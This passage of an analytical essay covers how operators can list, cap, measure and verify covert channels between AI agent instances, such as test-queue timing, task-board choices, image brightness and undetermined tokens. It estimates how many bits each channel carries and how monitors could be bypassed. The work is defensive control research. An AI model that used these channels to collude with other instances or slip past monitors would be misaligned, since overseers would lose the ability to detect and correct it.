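All the calculations so far assume that the operator knows what passes between instances. To verify a promise that no more than 10 bits will get through, someone has to check that the list of channels is complete and that every channel on it stays under its cap. A regulator or customer also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's word. Passing one of these checks doesn't guarantee passing the others, since even a perfectly accurate measurement of one channel doesn't rule out a second, unlisted channel.

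### Listing the channels

Analysts used to look for covert channels largely by guesswork. Kemmerer (1983), in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, replaced this with a table. Each row is an attribute of a shared resource, such as a file's contents, its size or whether it is locked. Each column is an operation that a program can perform. The analyst writes R in a cell if the operation reads the attribute and M if the operation modifies it. An attribute that no operation can modify, or that no operation can read, can't carry a message by itself.

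The remaining rows may contain a *storage channel*, in which one program changes an attribute and another detects the change. The two programs also need a way to start and stay synchronized. In a *timing channel*, the sender affects how long something takes and the receiver measures the delay, which requires a clock.

Suppose that two coding agents share a repository, a test runner and a task board, and can't message each other directly. The test runner posts its results on the board and keeps downloaded software packages in a cache. A simplified matrix would look like this:

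| Attribute | Commit a change | Read files | Run tests | Claim a task | View the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | R, M | R | R | | |
| Commit history | M | R | | | |
| Task status | | | M | R, M | R |
| Test queue | | | R, M | | |
| Package cache | | | R, M | | |
| Clock | R | R | R | R | R |

Every row except the clock's contains both letters. The agents can't change the time, but they can read it, which makes the test queue and the cache possible timing channels. Each agent can measure how long its tests take, and that depends partly on what the other agent has been doing.

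The next step is to add indirect reads. An agent that views the board sees the task status, which the test runner changes after reading the files, so the agent can learn something about the files even without access to the repository. Here, this step adds three entries (file contents, test queue and package cache) to each of the last two columns. An operator who blocked an agent from the repository but left it the board could easily overlook these entries.

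Finally, the analyst decides whether each entry is a potential covert channel. Kemmerer gives three reasons to dismiss an entry: the two programs already have a legal channel, the entry reveals nothing useful, or the sender and receiver are the same program.

The first of these reasons is unsafe to apply to AI teams. Kemmerer was looking for flows that an access policy forbids, such as a leak from a secret file to a program without clearance, so legal channels didn't matter for his purpose. An analyst who followed this rule would dismiss the repository because the agents are supposed to share it. But it is probably the widest channel between them, because a long file has room for many hidden bits. An operator worried about collusion needs to keep legal channels on the list and cap them too.

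Each row then needs a capacity. If the board shows 64 open tasks, an agent's choice of which to claim can carry 6 bits. If an agent can distinguish four test queue lengths, each observation can carry 2 bits. At one observation a minute, the queue could carry about 3,400 bits over the 28.7 hours of Anthropic's Fermat run.

Recent studies of agent systems list channels that an analyst could start from. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) identifies seven: the final output, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, visible reasoning and logs, and files or other products. These cover the repository and the board, but not the test queue, the cache or the timing of events. The study presents its list as complete for private information turning up in what agents write and store, but the list would not be complete for collusion.

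*AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for AI agents. It acknowledges that covert channels can't be eliminated and lists four that would remain: the timing of requests, the size of outputs, whether an agent makes a request at all, and its choice among acceptable answers. The proposed remedies include releasing requests in fixed time windows and padding outputs to a standard size.

Such measures narrow a channel without closing it. Suppose an agent makes at most one request a minute and an observer can see in which second it arrives. The 60 seconds and the option of sending nothing give 61 possibilities, which can carry 5.9 bits a minute. If the system releases requests only at the end of each minute, the observer sees only whether there was a request, which can carry 1 bit a minute. That would still add up to about 1,700 bits over the Fermat run. *AgenticOS* aims only for a rate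 that is difficult to exploit in practice, and such a rate wouldn't rule out a start signal.

Some channels are in equipment that the agents' developer never sees. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that shared caches, request batching and automatically adding servers can all reveal information through timing. Agents in separate sandboxes may still share the servers that run the model, so one agent's waiting time can depend on another's activity. An operator that rents the model from another company can't add these channels to the matrix without that company's help.

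### How much the list can miss

Kemmerer wrote that the matrix increases confidence that analysts have found every channel but doesn't guarantee that they have. Its first use on a real system, a secure network gateway, revealed channels that could carry up to 5,000 bits per second, though 20 was typical. The designers then blocked them or slowed them down. This shows that the method finds real leaks, but not how many it missed.

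The result of a covert channel analysis depends heavily on what the analyst reads. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) compares two analyses of a Unix-like system, one based on the system's manuals and the other on running an automated tool on its source code. The manual-based analysis missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. A developer who lists channels from the documentation of an agent's tools should expect similar gaps.

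Reading the code takes much longer. A manual analysis of one system, Secure Xenix, took two programmer-years. Automated tools saved labour but raised many false alarms. In another system, a tool reported 68 suspicious flows, of which only 14 led to covert channels. Gligor also warns that code for logging, debugging and performance monitoring can contain channels, though developers often considered it irrelevant to security and left it out of their formal specifications. Agent systems need a lot of this code, because operators want records of what their agents do.

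AI might reduce the labour of searching for channels, since models can read code much faster than people. But an operator who used instances of the same model for the search would have to consider whether they might collude with the instances they were examining.

Coding agents also break Kemmerer's assumptions that only one process is active at a time and that the operations form a known list. Agents run in parallel, and the programs they write can do things that their tool descriptions don't mention. The columns of the matrix should therefore be the basic operations that the sandbox permits, such as opening a file or a network connection. This is a good reason to permit few operations, even if each extra one looks harmless. The analyst has to update the matrix whenever the tools or the sandbox change.

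*Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of university lecture slides, describes the matrix as suitable for storage channels but not for timing channels. Kemmerer did use it for timing channels by adding a row for the clock. But if every operation can read the clock, almost any shared resource is a candidate timing channel, so the matrix does little to narrow the search. Drexler's advice to withhold the clock would help, provided the agents have no other way to measure time.

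Gligor also describes a stricter test, *noninterference*, which is based on effects instead of resources. One process is noninterfering with another if the second would get exactly the same outputs had the first never done anything. A proof of this covers every channel in the formal description of the system, including ones nobody has thought to list, but not anything the description leaves out, such as heat or shared hardware. The test also suits only instances that should have no contact. A reviewer's inputs are supposed to depend on the worker's output, so the two would fail even if they were honest.

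### Limits on traffic between machines

Once an operator has a list of channels, the simplest way to check a cap is to count the bytes that pass through them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype that does this for a different purpose. A government might want to check that a company is running existing AI models (*inference*) and not training new ones. Machines that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights, whereas machines that answer separate questions have little need to communicate.

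The prototype used two machines, or *nodes*, each with two graphics processors. In one comparison, training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the nodes, while inference sent about 10 kilobytes per second, or 100,000 times less. Other training runs averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second, which would make ordinary training impractically slow. Image generation reached about 700 kilobytes per second, or about 70% of the proposed limit.

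The monitor recorded traffic every 15 seconds, and the researchers averaged the roughly 20 samples in each five-minute period. Someone could time bursts of traffic to fall between samples, so the researchers also set an alert for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. A hard limit slows every burst, whether or not the monitor records it.

Loading a model onto the machines before inference also exceeded the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts or sending the model through a server that the inspector trusts. The second option seems safer, since a company could use the burst exception to send other data.

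They also tested DiLoCo, a training method that needs much less communication. Each node trained alone for 500 steps before exchanging its results. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still produced bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which easily triggered the alerts. At 1 megabyte per second, sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours, compared with nearly four months for 10 terabytes. A method that sends less data might therefore make training practical under the limit, as the researchers acknowledge. They also caution that four processors are a poor model of a large data centre.

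Even if this limit of 1 megabyte per second stopped all training, it would not stop instances from coordinating. At two bytes per token, it allows 500,000 tokens per second, or 1,250 messages of 400 tokens each. Choosing one of 1,024 plans takes 10 bits, so instances could communicate 800,000 such choices a second. Lowering the limit to 10 kilobytes per second, the average for inference, would still allow 5,000 tokens per second. Messages between two instances on the same node may also never cross the link between nodes.

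As with upload limits, a cap that hinders moving huge amounts of data leaves plenty of room for short signals. Counting bytes could help enforce a tight budget only on a link where legitimate messages are also tiny, such as one that accepts just short forms.

### Re-running a model's answers

An operator can get a much lower limit by working out how much of a message the sender was free to choose. Rinberg and colleagues do this in their check for stolen weights by replaying a model's answers on a trusted server.

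The checking server runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which gives the probability of every possible token at each position. This is usually at least three times as fast as generating the answer again, and the operator needs to check only a random sample.

In the experiments, rounding differences between runs left only about 2 per cent of tokens undetermined, and an attacker can hide information in those tokens. The researchers' scoring method rated about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens from one model as extremely suspicious. They reduced these false alarms with a second test based on how high the token ranked among the model's options.

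If a token can carry 17 bits and 0.5 per cent of that capacity remains, each token could hide 0.085 bits and a 500-token answer about 42 bits. That is enough for colluding instances to choose among 1,024 plans four times. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, cut the reported 200-fold slowdown in theft to about 100-fold, with results ranging from 60-fold to 118-fold across six models.

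Operators would also need to know how often the check raises false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues give the rate as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. For every million honest items checked, the first rate would mean fewer than 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100.

When false alarms are frequent, one suspicious answer proves little, so investigators may want to see many. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, the operator must check 460 answers to be 99 per cent sure of including at least one that does, and 12,460 to be equally sure of including at least 100.

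These results assume that the logs are accurate, that the attacker can't influence the random numbers or predict which answers the server will check, and that there are no side channels such as timing. The method can therefore check the cap on a known channel, but it depends on someone having already found and closed the others.

Replaying a run with the same inputs also can't expose a model that signals of its own accord, because an honest replay would reproduce the signal. Drexler's suggestion of rerunning a saved instance with altered inputs comes closer to what an operator needs. Suppose a worker knows which file is a planted test. The operator could replay the worker with the same seed but a different file as the test, and compare the messages it sends to the reviewer in each run. If the messages never change, apart from the small differences between honest runs, the worker probably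 isn't passing on which file is the test. If they do change, the operator has to judge whether the worker had a legitimate reason to mention it.

This amounts to testing noninterference one fact at a time. The operator has to guess which facts matter, and a hundred replays could miss a signal that appears only in rare circumstances. The altered version must also be realistic, or the instance might notice the test and behave differently.

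### Measuring what gets through

Operators often can't count the sender's options when the messages are pictures, sound or ordinary prose, so they may have to measure leaks instead. Metere tested the defences described earlier by hiding random bits in messages, passing the messages through the defences and having a decoder try to recover the bits. The mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits is an estimate of the remaining leak.

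Metere rejects the common shortcut of calculating the leak from how often the decoder is right, because a decoder that only guesses will rarely score exactly 50 per cent in a limited number of trials. The shortcut treats a score of 49 or 51 per cent as a small leak, so it almost never shows that a channel is closed. Metere's measure gives zero if the decoder's output is the same whatever the sender hid.

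| What could carry information | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine detail in an image | Decoder right 100% of the time | 50.6% |
| Overall brightness of an image | About 8 bits per image | At most 3 bits |
| Order of four images | About 4.6 bits | 0 bits |
| Sound too high to hear | Decoder right 100% of the time | 52.7% |
| Sound too quiet to notice | Decoder right 99.4% of the time | 51.1% |

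Brightness is the only property that the defences limited but couldn't remove, because making every image equally bright would spoil many of them. The software allows eight brightness levels, so each image's brightness can carry 3 bits. A 100-bit budget would therefore last for 33 images. With two levels, it would last for 100 images, but they would look worse.

Metere tested nine text channels. The default setting completely closed five and left four fully open, although it flagged every attempt to use those four. Full enforcement closed all nine. Rounding message send times still let about a fifth of the information through the timing channel. Sending messages on a fixed schedule closed that channel in the tests, but users had to wait longer for replies.

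The limit on brightness is more reliable than the zeros, because it follows from the number of levels and doesn't depend on which decoder Metere used. Metere acknowledges that the default image setting leaves some capacity for a more sophisticated sender, because removing it could visibly damage the image. Metere makes no general claim about data hidden in audible sound. Images and recordings signed by an approved program bypass these defences, so a colluding instance could avoid them if it got its output signed.

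Older guidance calls for worst-case measurements. Gligor recommends measuring a channel at its fastest, with no other programs running to add noise. Two channels in Secure Xenix were measured at about 48 and 0.5 bits per second, so a designer can't assume that one channel is as slow as another. Designers should also consider that several channels could be used together, although the official criteria didn't require this.

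Logs are a poor substitute for a measured limit. Gligor notes that an operation may be innocent or part of a covert channel, and the log often looks the same either way. Even when investigators detect a leak, they may not know what it contained, because the sender could have encrypted it. This matters if, as Schroeder de Witt argues, the harm depends more on which fact leaked than on the number of bits.

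### Evidence for an outsider

A company may measure every channel correctly and still be unable to prove it to anyone else. In the prototype by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the monitoring software ran on the company's own machines, so the company could change the results. They call this version "trivially spoofable". An outsider would need to know that the monitor covers every link between nodes and that nobody has altered its reports.

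They discuss three kinds of evidence, which differ in how much an outsider has to trust the company:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operator attestation: the company declares that its reports are complete and accurate | What the company has promised, and who is responsible if it is false | Lies, honest mistakes and channels the company doesn't know about |
| Trusted hardware: a security chip or a protected part of a processor signs a record of the software and its reports | That a particular monitor ran and that nobody altered its reports after it signed them | Links the monitor doesn't cover, and faults in the monitor or the hardware |
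| Network taps: a device copies the traffic on a cable for inspection | What passed along that cable, including its content | Traffic inside a machine, cables without a tap, and signals in messages that look normal |

Operator attestation takes little work, and a company could start using it straight away. It may be enough between parties that already trust each other, or where a false declaration would bring heavy penalties. But a company can't honestly declare that its system lacks a channel it has never looked for.

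Trusted hardware makes tampering harder, but it doesn't ensure that reports are complete. The prototype monitored only the main network connection and the connections between processors within each node. It left out other network cards and the separate networks that staff use to manage the machines. Even if trusted hardware made its reports authentic, they could still omit a large amount of traffic. Someone would have to inspect the machines and their cables to rule that out.

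Network taps reduce the need to trust the company's software, because the inspector gets a separate copy of the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two other groups have built prototypes. A full system might record the prompts and answers and rerun some of them on other machines, much as Rinberg and colleagues propose. This requires access to content that the company or its customers may want to keep private. An interconnect limit, by contrast, can work on encrypted traffic because it depends only on the volume of traffic.

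An inspector who reruns answers also needs a copy of the model's weights, which creates another confinement problem. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the checking server could be allowed to send out only its decisions. A million yes/no decisions can carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is a tiny part of a one-terabyte model. But if the server also held a short password, its first few hundred decisions could reveal it. Rinberg and colleagues also propose several checking servers run by independent teams, so that an attacker would have to compromise more than one.

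In a team like the one that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, the best place for these checks would be the gateway between the instances and their shared stores. The operator could make the gateway enforce fixed formats and keep a running total of the bits those formats allow. Trusted hardware could show which version of its software the gateway was running, and an inspector could use a tap to compare the total with the actual messages. Together, these could give an outsider fairly good evidence that the gateway was enforcing its cap.

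They wouldn't show that the instances could not bypass the gateway. For that, an inspector would need the design and source code, including those of any company that supplies the model or the servers. Gligor asks developers to use search methods whose results independent evaluators can reproduce. The evaluators could build their own matrix and then try to pass a harmless test signal between two instances that should have no contact.

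If the signal arrives, the operator's list is incomplete. If it doesn't, the evaluators have learned only that they couldn't find a route in the time they had. A later change to the software or servers could also open a new route, so the operator would need to repeat the search after each important change and not rely on the old result in the meantime.
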